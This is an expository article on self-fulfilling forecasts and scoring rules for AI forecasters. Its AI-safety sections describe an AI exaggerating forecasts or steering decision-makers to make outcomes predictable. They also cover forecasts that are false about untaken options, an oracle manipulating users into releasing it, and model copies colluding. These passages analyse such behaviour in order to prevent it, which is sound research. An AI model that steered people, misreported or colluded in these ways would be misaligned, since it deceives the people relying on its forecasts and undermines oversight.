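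This regress, in which each correction calls for another, once seemed to rule out accurate public forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, replied using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology. For a single yes-or-no event, let f(p) be the probability of the event after a forecast of p is published. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, its graph must meet the line f(p) = p at some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is accurate even after it is published. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to forecasts over several outcomes.

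An accurate forecast can exist even if repeated corrections never settle on it. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 50 percent is accurate, but a forecaster who starts at 30 percent corrects to 70, then back to 30, and so on forever.

### Objections to the proof

Some critics objected to the assumption of continuity. The cosmologist John Barrow argued in his book *Impossibility* that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices. The economist Steven Durlauf wrote in a review that this argument "completely misses the point", and Barrow defended it in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*.

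Barrow is right that the theorem needs continuity, but discrete choices often matter little in practice. If 1,000 voters each switch sides at a different forecast, the vote share changes in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. An exactly accurate forecast may not exist, but some forecast will be within a tenth of a point of the result. If people's choices are partly random, the probability of each choice can also change smoothly with the forecast, even though the choices are discrete. The objection is much stronger when one person decides, or when many people switch at the same forecast.

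Critics also complained that mathematics alone cannot establish facts about society, even facts about what is possible, and that the proof was unnecessary because public election forecasts had already come true. Philosophers cared about the issue because some of them took self-altering predictions to mark a fundamental difference between social and physical science, as *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), a paper written to refute Simon, explains. But the theorem makes only a conditional claim, that an accurate forecast exists if responses are continuous. That is enough to defeat the argument that the regress makes accuracy impossible. Whether real responses are continuous is an empirical question. (Simon returned to the subject four decades later in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).)

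A more technical objection concerns what a forecast reveals. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of exchange under uncertainty and found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

This can happen with informed users. Suppose an assistant forecasts whether a shop will sell out. The shop's stock is equally likely to be small or large, and the assistant knows which. If customers do not know, the shop sells out with probability 0.6 when the stock is small and 0.4 when it is large. If they do know, fewer come when the stock is small and more come when it is large, so the probability is 0.5 either way.

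If the assistant gives different forecasts for small and large stock, customers who know its policy can infer the stock, and the probability becomes 0.5 in both cases, so at least one forecast is wrong. If it gives the same forecast in both cases, customers learn nothing about the stock, and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which a single number cannot match. So the assistant cannot make an accurate forecast that uses everything it knows. If it always says 50 percent, it is right on average, but customers don't get the information about stock that made the assistant worth asking.

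Even when an accurate forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the forecast. He also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension of the model to farm prices, in which, under certain conditions, prices converge to equilibrium if the public forecast is perfect but never reach it if the forecast is even slightly wrong.

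### One accurate forecast, several or none

In the deadline example, changing the forecast by ten points changes the probability by only five, so the response is *damped*. A damped response has exactly one fixed point. If there were two, moving the forecast from one to the other would change the probability by the same amount as the forecast, which damping rules out. Repeated correction also converges on the fixed point, because each step in the deadline example halves the remaining error.

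The bank run in Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, has three accurate forecasts. A newspaper's AI announces the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability |
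|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

The bank's finances are the same in every row. A forecast of 10 percent reassures most depositors, and a forecast of 90 percent frightens them into causing the run. Both forecasts are accurate, and so is a forecast of 60 percent. No forecast is off by more than about eight points, so someone checking the AI's record would find it hard to fault any of them.

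If the AI keeps revising its forecast to match the probability it has just produced, its starting forecast determines which of the three fixed points it reaches. The forecast drifts down to 10 percent if it starts at 50, and up to 90 percent if it starts at 70. It stays at 60 percent only if it starts exactly there. An AI whose only goal is to correct its errors can therefore end up at either a safe bank or a likely run.

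An assistant cannot give an accurate forecast to a user who always does the opposite of what the forecast suggests. For example, a user might ask how likely she is to go to the gym tomorrow, then go if the forecast is 50 percent or less and stay home if it is higher. The probability that she goes is then always 0 or 100 percent. Neither is accurate when announced, because she goes if told 0 percent and stays home if told 100 percent.

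The assistant can still predict her behaviour. If it says 30 percent, she will go, and it could write that prediction down and seal it in an envelope. But any probability it tells her will be inaccurate. A milder contrarian who tossed a coin on hearing exactly 50 percent would not cause this problem, because that forecast would be accurate.

### Trust and self-fulfilling forecasts

If nobody believes a forecast, it doesn't affect the outcome, so the response function is flat and the only accurate forecast is the probability that would have held anyway. As people trust the forecast more, it influences the outcome more, which can create new fixed points.

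In the bank example, suppose that depositors would put the probability of a run at 10 percent without a forecast. When they hear one, they move their estimate a share t of the way from 10 percent to the announced number, then act on that estimate according to the formula above. With full trust (t = 1), the accurate forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent. With t below about 0.97, only 10 percent is accurate. The exact threshold depends on this formula, but the example shows how a forecaster's reputation can make an alarming forecast accurate when it would otherwise have been false.

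Whether trust has this effect depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy. When everyone is a tracker, a public forecast that people fully believe can come true even if the forecaster could not have made a correct private one, and the main obstacle to accuracy is a lack of credibility. When a significant share are hermits, he finds that forecasters who can make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one without knowing how far people will believe it.

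A forecaster's record of success is also weaker evidence of knowledge when the forecasts influence events. In Kopec's example, an economist with a worthless theory predicts that a sound bank will fail, customers panic, and the bank fails. If the announcement was enough to cause the failure whether or not the theory was true, the failure is no evidence for the theory.

When a forecast has a weaker influence on the outcome, its success can become stronger or weaker evidence for the hypothesis behind it, or even evidence against it. Kopec considers an election with three voters who decide by tossing coins. An analyst predicts that X will win because she thinks one particular voter will vote for X. If she says nothing, a win for X is three times as likely if her hypothesis is true as if it is false. If her announcement persuades a second voter to back X, a win is only twice as likely. With other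 reactions to the announcement, the ratio can rise to four or fall to three-quarters, in which case the success of the prediction counts against the hypothesis. A user who trusts an assistant because its forecasts come true therefore has to ask how much of that success happened because people like her believed the forecasts. If she doesn't, each self-fulfilling forecast can increase her trust, which can help the next one come true.

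Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a prediction machine, prompted several posts on AI safety forums in October 2019 about whether an AI built only to predict would learn to exploit the effect of its forecasts on events. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a system would not make self-fulfilling forecasts by default. It might know that a machine called Predict-O-Matic exists without giving that machine any special role in its reasoning, much as a person can study brains without observing her own.

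Some commenters replied that training could favour self-fulfilling forecasts anyway. If the system's forecasts affect the data that later trains it, a version that happens to find fixed points will make fewer errors, and training will select it. One accepted that this probably would not happen if the system trained only on data it could not influence and then stopped learning. On this view, the risk depends mostly on how developers train and deploy the system.

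The discussion also produced a scenario that requires the system to trust a forecaster's record but not to be self-aware. Suppose the system has noticed that a certain machine's forecasts always seem to come true, and an important person is about to consult that machine. The machine may be the system itself or another one like it. The system drafts a future in which the machine forecasts X, then works out that people would react by bringing about a different outcome, X′. Because this contradicts the machine's record, the system changes the forecast in its draft to X′ and keeps revising until the forecast and the outcome agree. In the bank example, a draft that began at 70 percent would end at 90.

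The participants suggested asking such a system what would happen if everybody ignored its forecast. The answer cannot be self-fulfilling in the same way, but it describes a situation that no longer holds once people act on it. The user still has to work out what will happen after she and others have heard it.

### Accurate forecasts without continuity

The classical theorem shows only that accurate forecasts exist when responses are continuous. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a method for finding accurate forecasts even if f has jumps and the forecaster doesn't know f. The method needs many cases to learn from, and its forecasts have to be partly random.

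Accuracy here means passing a set of tests. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a case, p its forecast, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Each test is a function c(x, p) that gives some cases more weight than others. The forecasts are accurate to within ε if, for every test in the set,

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over cases, with outcomes that already include people's reactions. A test that weights all cases equally checks whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of the event. Other tests check particular groups of people or ranges of forecasts.

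One suitable algorithm chooses each new forecast by weighting its past errors, with more weight on those from similar cases and similar forecasts. It forecasts 100 percent if the weighted errors show that forecasts have been too low even near 100 percent, and 0 if they have been too high even near 0. Otherwise it picks a number at which the weighted errors cancel out. After n rounds, the forecaster picks one of its n past forecasting rules at random for each new case. The error on the tests shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many cases halve it. The random mixture stays accurate on new cases only if people keep responding in the same way, which they may not do if their trust in the forecaster changes.

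Randomness lets the method handle the contrarian. Suppose the assistant forecasts 49.9 percent on half of all days and 50.1 percent on the other half. She goes to the gym on every 49.9 percent day and never on a 50.1 percent day, so she goes half the time, which matches the average forecast. A test that changes smoothly with p barely distinguishes 49.9 from 50.1, so it shows almost no error. Perdomo's algorithm guarantees accuracy on such smooth tests. But the forecasts are not calibrated in the ordinary sense, since she goes on all of the 49.9 percent days. From her own point of view, the forecast is off by about 50 percentage points every day.

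### Why an accurate forecast may be a bad one

Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass all such tests and still be as uninformative as possible. In his example, the probability of the event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is accurate, but the errors cancel if the forecaster switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more. The event then happens about half the time, and the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast produces in this example. If the forecaster always said 0, the event would happen 1 percent of the time and the average squared error would be 0.01. But this forecast would fail the test for the overall average, because it is always one point too low.

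The record would not show the missed opportunity. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a forecaster who passes the right tests is *performatively stable*, meaning that no rival in a chosen comparison group would have had a lower squared error on the same outcomes. But a rival's forecasts would have produced different outcomes. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that an auditor can check stability from the data one model produces. To show that a model is the best available, the auditor would have to know what every alternative would have caused.

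More predictable outcomes are not always better for the people involved. Some schools, for example, use forecasts to prevent students from dropping out. Suppose every student has a 60 percent risk of dropping out without extra help and a 20 percent risk with it, and the school helps those whose forecast risk is above 50 percent. A forecast of 60 percent is then wrong, because the student gets help and her risk falls to 20 percent. A forecast of 20 percent is also wrong, because she gets no help and her risk stays at 60 percent. The forecaster can achieve Perdomo's kind of accuracy by saying 50 percent for three-quarters of the students and slightly more for the rest. Only the smaller group then gets help, so 60 percent of the larger group and 20 percent of the smaller one drop out, which is half of all students, as forecast. If the forecaster had said 60 percent for everyone, every student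 would have been helped and only 20 percent would have dropped out.

This result depends on the school taking the forecasts at face value. A school that knew the assistant's policy would realise that students with a forecast of 50 percent have a 60 percent risk without help, and would help them too. It could also read "20 percent" as "20 percent, given that you will help", which would make that forecast accurate. The response function therefore depends partly on what users know about the policy, and a good forecast that naive users would make false can be accurate when users are informed.

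It would be simpler to give two forecasts, 60 percent without help and 20 percent with it. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could similarly forecast a customer's risk of default at each interest rate, since a high forecast can raise the rate and so make default more likely. This works when the forecast affects the outcome through one known decision. It is much harder in a bank run, where the outcome depends on thousands of depositors who are all reacting to the same forecast.

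An informed depositor may know that a forecast of 10 percent would have been just as accurate, and even that the AI chose 90 percent to sell newspapers. She still has good reason to withdraw her money, because the other depositors have heard 90 percent too. The AI can't choose between the two forecasts on accuracy alone, and rewarding it for accuracy raises other problems. Oesterheld and colleagues say that an AI forecaster would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all. Failing that, they suggest using one that reports fixed points only where there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable.

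## Rewarding an assistant for honest forecasts

A developer who wants accurate forecasts can score each one after the outcome is known and train the assistant to score highly. Whether this makes the assistant honest depends on the *scoring rule*, the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting its true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower expected score.

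### Why proper scoring rules reward honesty

A common example for yes-or-no events is the quadratic score,

1 − 2(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An assistant that says 60 percent scores 0.68 if the event happens and 0.28 if it doesn't. If it believes the true probability is q, its expected score for saying p is

1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The term with (p − q)² is a penalty for inaccuracy, which disappears when p = q. The term with q(1 − q) is a penalty for unpredictability, which is largest when the event has a 50 percent chance and zero when the outcome is certain. An assistant that cannot influence the event cannot change the unpredictability penalty, so it does best to report q. If it believes the probability is 60 percent, its expected reward is 0.52 for reporting 60 percent, 0.44 for 80 percent and 0.20 for 100 percent.

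The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers already use it to train language models to predict text. Under every strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster expects a higher score at some probabilities than at others, which is a problem only if the forecaster can change the probability.

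### When the forecast influences the event

Suppose an assistant publicly forecasts whether a fundraising campaign will reach its target, and people give more readily to a campaign they expect to succeed. The only accurate forecast is 60 percent. If the assistant announces something else, the true probability moves by a fraction a of the difference:

f(p) = 0.6 + a(p − 0.6).

The table shows which forecast earns the highest expected quadratic score. The accurate forecast of 60 percent always earns 0.520.

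| Influence a | Best report | True probability after the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 0.520 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 61.3% | 0.523 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.536 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.600 |

In the last row, the campaign succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The assistant scores 1 − 2(1 − p)² if it succeeds and 1 − 2p² if it fails, so its expected score is

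(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − 2(1 − p)²) + (0.7 − 0.5p)(1 − 2p²) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

The squared and cubed terms cancel, and the expected score rises steadily with p. The assistant therefore maximizes its expected score by announcing that success is certain, even though one in five such campaigns will fail.

Some exaggeration increases the assistant's reward even when the forecast has little influence. Near the accurate forecast, the gain from a more predictable outcome exceeds the penalty for inaccuracy, because the gain grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration and the penalty grows with its square. The exception in this example would be an accurate forecast of exactly 50 percent, where moving in either direction is equally attractive and a small move gains almost nothing.

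A reader who knows the assistant's policy cannot always undo the exaggeration. With a = 0.5, the best report is 100 percent whenever the accurate forecast is above 50 percent. If most people take that report at face value, the informed reader can infer from it only that the true probability is now between 75 and 100 percent.

The distortion can be mild and even useful. In the earlier example of the user who works harder when she is more worried about a deadline, the accurate forecast of her chance of missing it was 40 percent. The highest-scoring report under the quadratic score is 42.5 percent, which worries her into working a little more and lowers the chance to about 39 percent. In the bank-run example, the highest-scoring report is that a run is 100 percent certain, which makes a run about 95 percent likely. That report scores about 0.89, compared with at most 0.84 for any reassuring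 forecast. In both examples, the score rewards the assistant only for making the outcome predictable, so any benefit to users is a matter of chance.

### How large the errors can be

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the problem can arise with any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the quadratic score. They assume that the forecaster knows the response function and that whoever sets the reward does not. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a damped response for which that probability is the only accurate forecast but a different report scores higher. They also show that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and highest-scoring.

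They also prove a limit on the error. Let L be the largest fraction of a change in the forecast that can carry over to the true probability. Under the quadratic score, the best report p for a yes-or-no event satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|.

With L = 0.1, the best report is therefore wrong by at most five percentage points. The campaign example reaches this limit when a = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4.

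For two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. The error depends on the ratio between the slope of an honest forecaster's expected score, as a function of the probability p, and its curvature. If the expected score grows like e^(Kp), that ratio is 1/K everywhere and the error is at most L/K. The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. To keep the error within one percentage point when L = 0.5, K must be 50, and a small mistake near a probability of two-thirds then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much as the same mistake near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. They expect an AI trained this way might forecast badly where the stakes are low, and they prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has the same defect.

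Under such a rule, the forecaster still prefers some accurate forecasts to others. In the bank-run example, the forecaster prefers the forecast near 90 percent if the rewards rise with the probability of a run, and the one near 10 percent if they fall with it.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster has little influence, the error a designer must tolerate shrinks only in proportion to that influence. An assistant forecasting a three-candidate election would face this problem.

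The researchers generated 1,000 random linear response functions with five possible outcomes to see how large errors typically are. They computed the best report under the quadratic score for the 948 functions where the calculation finished in time, and measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities. The average error was 0.10, and a quarter of the cases were above 0.138. The forecaster's influence correlated only moderately with the error (0.31), and the location of the accurate forecast mattered more. These results show what the incentive rewards for an ideal forecaster in a toy model, but they don't show how any trained AI behaves.

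### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

The assistant gains from exaggerating only if something in its training or reasoning accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome. A developer can instead hold the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast to fit them. In this repeated correction, described earlier, if the assistant says 100 percent and campaigns then succeed 80 percent of the time, training moves the forecast towards 80. Under a strictly proper rule, the forecasts this process leaves unchanged, called performatively stable, are exactly the accurate ones.

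Oesterheld and colleagues show that two other arrangements have a similar effect. In *no-regret learning*, a forecaster learns over many rounds to do nearly as well as it could have by reporting differently on the same outcomes. A forecaster that kept reporting 100 percent would accumulate regret, because it would have scored better on those outcomes by reporting 80. They prove that regret per round vanishes only if the prediction error does too. In a prediction market, where people bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast, a trader with little weight can barely change the event by moving the price. If every trader has little weight, the equilibrium price is close to an accurate forecast.

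These methods produce accurate forecasts when an accurate forecast exists and the learning process reaches it. They also remove the reward for steering people to make outcomes more predictable. But the forecast still influences people, and as in the bank-run example, the starting point can determine which accurate forecast the AI settles on.

Sometimes no accurate forecast is possible. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. As with the school's dropout forecasts, no forecast for these patients is accurate, so training moves the forecast back and forth across the threshold. An AI that instead optimised its score with full knowledge of its influence would forecast exactly 70 percent,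 because the patient would then get no extra care and would probably die, which is easier to predict than the result of treatment.

Training on fixed outcomes also doesn't guarantee that an AI will ignore its influence later. Hudson lists several ways the AI might come to exploit that influence. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or learn from historical data and then apply the same aim where its forecasts affect outcomes. Developers or markets might select models for their measured accuracy, and future training methods might not work by gradually adjusting models to past outcomes.

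### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

A developer can prevent an assistant's answers from influencing the outcomes used to score them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a *counterfactual oracle*, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. With some small probability, an *erasure* occurs, in which the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise, the system gives the oracle a score of zero and shuts it down before anyone reads the answer.

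Let E be the event that the oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it. The oracle's reward is I_E × S, where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting what it expects to happen given E. Its reward is zero whenever people read its answer, whatever the answer says, so it has no reason to steer them. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this scheme for the worst case, an oracle with unlimited intelligence that would manipulate its users into releasing it if that increased its reward.

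An example with 26 fictional companies illustrates the difference between unread and public forecasts. If nobody sees the forecast, a company makes a fixed profit. If investors and customers see it, the profit is 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. A small neural network trained only on cases where the forecast was erased before anyone read it learned to predict the unread profits almost perfectly, but its error on public forecasts never approached zero. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw the forecast, the network predicts 6, and the company makes 7.8 when that forecast is public. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

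The method removes the incentive to steer but gives up accuracy about what will happen. This can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help keep the predicted events from happening. A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts on it tells them what they need to prevent.

It also has practical drawbacks. The system must check each answer without human help, in a way that is hard to manipulate. Someone who asks whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if doctors would test the treatment even after an erasure. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer. And because the oracle learns only from erasures, an erasure rate of 1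 percent gives it about one training example per hundred questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant where erasures occur only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning, so the system never has to withhold a real answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider limiting the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no". This limits how much it can do with an answer, but it doesn't remove the reward for steering. If the oracle earns points for naming the share that will rise most next week, and investors buy whatever it names, it can pick the share its answer will push up most. They recommend using such an oracle only for questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

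### Forecasts for each possible action

Like the school, the hospital with the intensive care unit could ask for two forecasts. The honest answers are 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it, and both remain true whatever the hospital does.

But the hospital can only score the forecast for the option it chooses. If the assistant is honest, the patient gets extra care and the expected quadratic score is 0.68. If it says 90 percent without extra care and 95 percent with it, the patient gets no extra care and the expected score is 0.82. The assistant's record looks perfect because its forecast for the chosen option is exactly right and its false forecast for extra care is never tested.

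Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the scoring rule cannot fix this for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. Hudson explains that the theorem applies to *symmetric* rules, which treat all outcomes alike and so do not require the designer to say which outcomes are good. Under any such rule, the forecaster can sometimes gain by misleading the decision-maker about which option is best.

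Markets have the same problem. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, depending on which has the higher chance of profit in a market forecast. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting that forecast.

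### Choosing at random

In an earlier paper, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, showed that the decision-maker can restore honesty by sometimes choosing at random. She takes each action a with some known probability d_a and divides the score for that action by d_a. The expected score is then

Σ_a d_a × (1/d_a) × s_a = Σ_a s_a,

where s_a is the expected score of the forecast for action a under an ordinary strictly proper rule. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them and loses by misreporting about any action.

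This gives experts a reason to forecast accurately for every action and removes their incentive to steer the decision, at least if they care only about the score for their current forecast. An expert who can forecast several times may still mislead other experts so they can correct them later.

Chen and colleagues also proved that these incentives require every action, even a terrible one, to have some chance of being taken. If the hospital withheld extra care from 5 percent of the patients who should get it, average mortality across all such patients would rise from 20 to 23.5 percent. It could instead withhold care from one in a thousand, but the score for those cases would be multiplied by a thousand. If a market pays these scores in money, its possible losses grow without limit as the random choices become rarer.

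The decision-maker can avoid randomising by asking for a recommendation and paying the expert according to how well it turns out. A hospital that paid for each survivor would get the right recommendation, because the expert would want the patient to live. This aligns the expert's incentive to steer the decision with what the hospital wants, but it doesn't give the hospital accurate probabilities. The hospital also has to specify in advance how good every outcome is, which is easy for survival but hard for most of what people ask an assistant. Hudson adds that this payment scheme can fail when an outcome changes the person's preferences or her ability to report them.

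### Forecasters who compete on accuracy

Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The scores always add up to zero. If an easier decision raises one forecaster's score, it raises its rival's by the same amount, so neither gains from making the world more predictable. (The competing advisers discussed earlier had different goals, whereas these forecasters care only about outscoring each other.)

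The decision-maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In the simplest version, she believes the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters in the hospital falsely claim that extra care leads to a 95 percent risk of death. The hospital withholds care, and both score zero because they gave the same honest forecast for withholding it. Either could gain by giving the true figure of 20 percent, because the hospital would then provide the care and the honest forecaster would beat its rival by 2 × (0.95 − 0.2)², or about 1.1 points. A forecaster that makes a bad option look good also loses, because the hospital takes that option and the false forecast is scored against the outcome.

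Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the truth, and gets accurate forecasts for it. This holds under symmetric rules, so she does not have to tell the designer what she values. The mechanism therefore removes the forecasters' incentive to steer her choice. For the other actions, forecasters have no reason to lie but may have only a weak reason to be accurate. A decision-maker who wants accurate forecasts for those actions too can choose at random among the ones she finds acceptable, whereas Chen and colleagues' method requires her to include dangerous ones.

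Actions also have to be specific enough that the forecasters can't influence how they are carried out. In Hudson's example, if a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasters can still influence what he orders. They might predict that he won't enjoy the meal so that he chooses something cheap. Listing every dish at every restaurant makes the set of actions very large, but Hudson shows that the forecasters can narrow it down through a short series of comparisons without losing the incentive to be honest.

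A longer version of the paper, Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), proves that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this, and concludes that such incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident. It also reports experiments in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where Hudson deliberately trained the models in a way that rewarded influence over the decision. Models with ordinary scoring became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

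Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. When the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model, it reduced steering faster and by more than just removing the reward for influence. With identical copies, the two methods worked about equally well.

The main weakness is that the theory assumes all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. A forecaster that knew more than its rival about one treatment would expect to win whenever the hospital chose that treatment, so it would again have a reason to steer the hospital toward it, like the expert with better information about solar energy. Hudson's two slightly different forecasters disagreed without becoming dishonest, but this is limited evidence from a toy environment. The theory also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores, but two copies of a model that shared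 some other goal might cooperate to pursue it.

### When conditional forecasts are reliable

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) work out more generally when forecasts conditional on an action can be accurate. In their example, a government hears forecasts of Covid-19 cases with and without social distancing, then decides whether to introduce it.

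If people who heard the forecasts also chose to stay at home, the number of cases that would occur without distancing rules would depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how people respond, accurate conditional forecasts are guaranteed to exist only if the conditions cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. They acknowledge that assuming this may be hard to justify in practice.

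Even where it holds, no ordinary proper scoring rule guarantees accurate forecasts for every way people might use them. In the hospital, the assistant lied only about the option nobody took. But suppose a decision-maker would take a hard-to-predict action after every honest forecast, and an easy-to-predict one only after a particular false forecast about that action. The assistant might then score best by giving that false forecast, and even the forecast for the chosen action would be wrong. Boeken and colleagues offer two ways around this problem.

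One approach, for a decision-maker who takes the action that looks best, is to reward good results and add a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose the hospital gives the assistant 1 point if the patient survives, plus half of an accuracy score, 1 − (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of survival and y is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. An honest assistant leads the hospital to provide extra care and expects 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 1.22 points. If it steers the hospital away from extra care, it expects at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.91, or about 0.56. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected results between any two actions, or the assistant might steer the hospital to a worse action to earn it. With a small enough bonus, the assistant does best by forecasting the chosen action accurately and leading the hospital to the action with the best expected results. Like payment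 for recommendations, this approach requires the hospital to know what it values, but the hospital must also know how much the actions' expected results differ.

The other is to stop rewarding predictability. Suppose the assistant gives the same forecast p in n similar cases, and the event happens in a share r of them. The decision-maker charges it a penalty of

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtraction removes the average effect of chance, so the expected penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. In the campaign example with a = 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.04 for saying 100 percent and zero for saying 60 percent, so the assistant again does best by forecasting honestly. In the bank-run example, an assistant would gain nothing by choosing 90 percent over 10, but it would also have no reason to prefer 10.

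This scheme secures accurate forecasts for the actions people take, provided an accurate forecast exists, and removes the reward for making outcomes predictable. But it does not penalise the assistant for steering decisions. An assistant that talked the hospital out of extra care would go unpenalised as long as its forecast for patients without extra care was right. The hospital could detect a false forecast about extra care only by giving that care to some patients anyway. The decision-maker also needs at least two comparable cases for each action. A hospital sees many similar patients, but a newspaper forecasting a run on one bank has no comparable cases to average over.

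## Advising many users at once

When one assistant advises many people, each person can infer something from their own recommendation about the world and about what the assistant probably told the others. A driver whose app sends her down a side street can guess that it is sending other drivers down the main road. If their choices affect how long her trip takes, she has to consider both the road conditions and the other drivers' likely routes when deciding whether to follow the advice.

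### Correlated equilibrium

Two drivers approach a crossing from different roads, and each can stop or go. Each would most like to go while the other stops, but if both go, they crash. Each cell in the table lists the first driver's payoff, then the second driver's.

| | Second driver stops | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver stops | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

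*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) describes the traffic light as one solution to the game economists call chicken, because drivers can treat the signals as suggested actions.

Suppose an assistant picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only her own part. If it tells her to go, she knows it told the other driver to stop, because it never tells both to go. Going then gives her 7 and stopping gives her 6, so she goes. If it tells her to stop, it is equally likely to have told the other driver to stop or to go. Stopping gives her 6 or 2, an average of 4, while going gives her 7 or 0, an average of 3.5, so she stops. Each driver therefore follows whichever recommendation she gets, and her expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

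The drivers cannot do as well without the assistant. In one kind of equilibrium, one driver always goes and the other always stops, which gives them an average of 4.5. In the other, each independently stops with probability 2/3, so each expects about 4.67 and they crash one time in nine. The assistant could raise each driver's expected payoff from 5 to 5.25. Half of the time, it would tell both to stop, and the rest of the time it would tell one to go and the other to stop, with each driver going equally often. If it told both to stop any more often, a driver who heard "stop" would do better to go.

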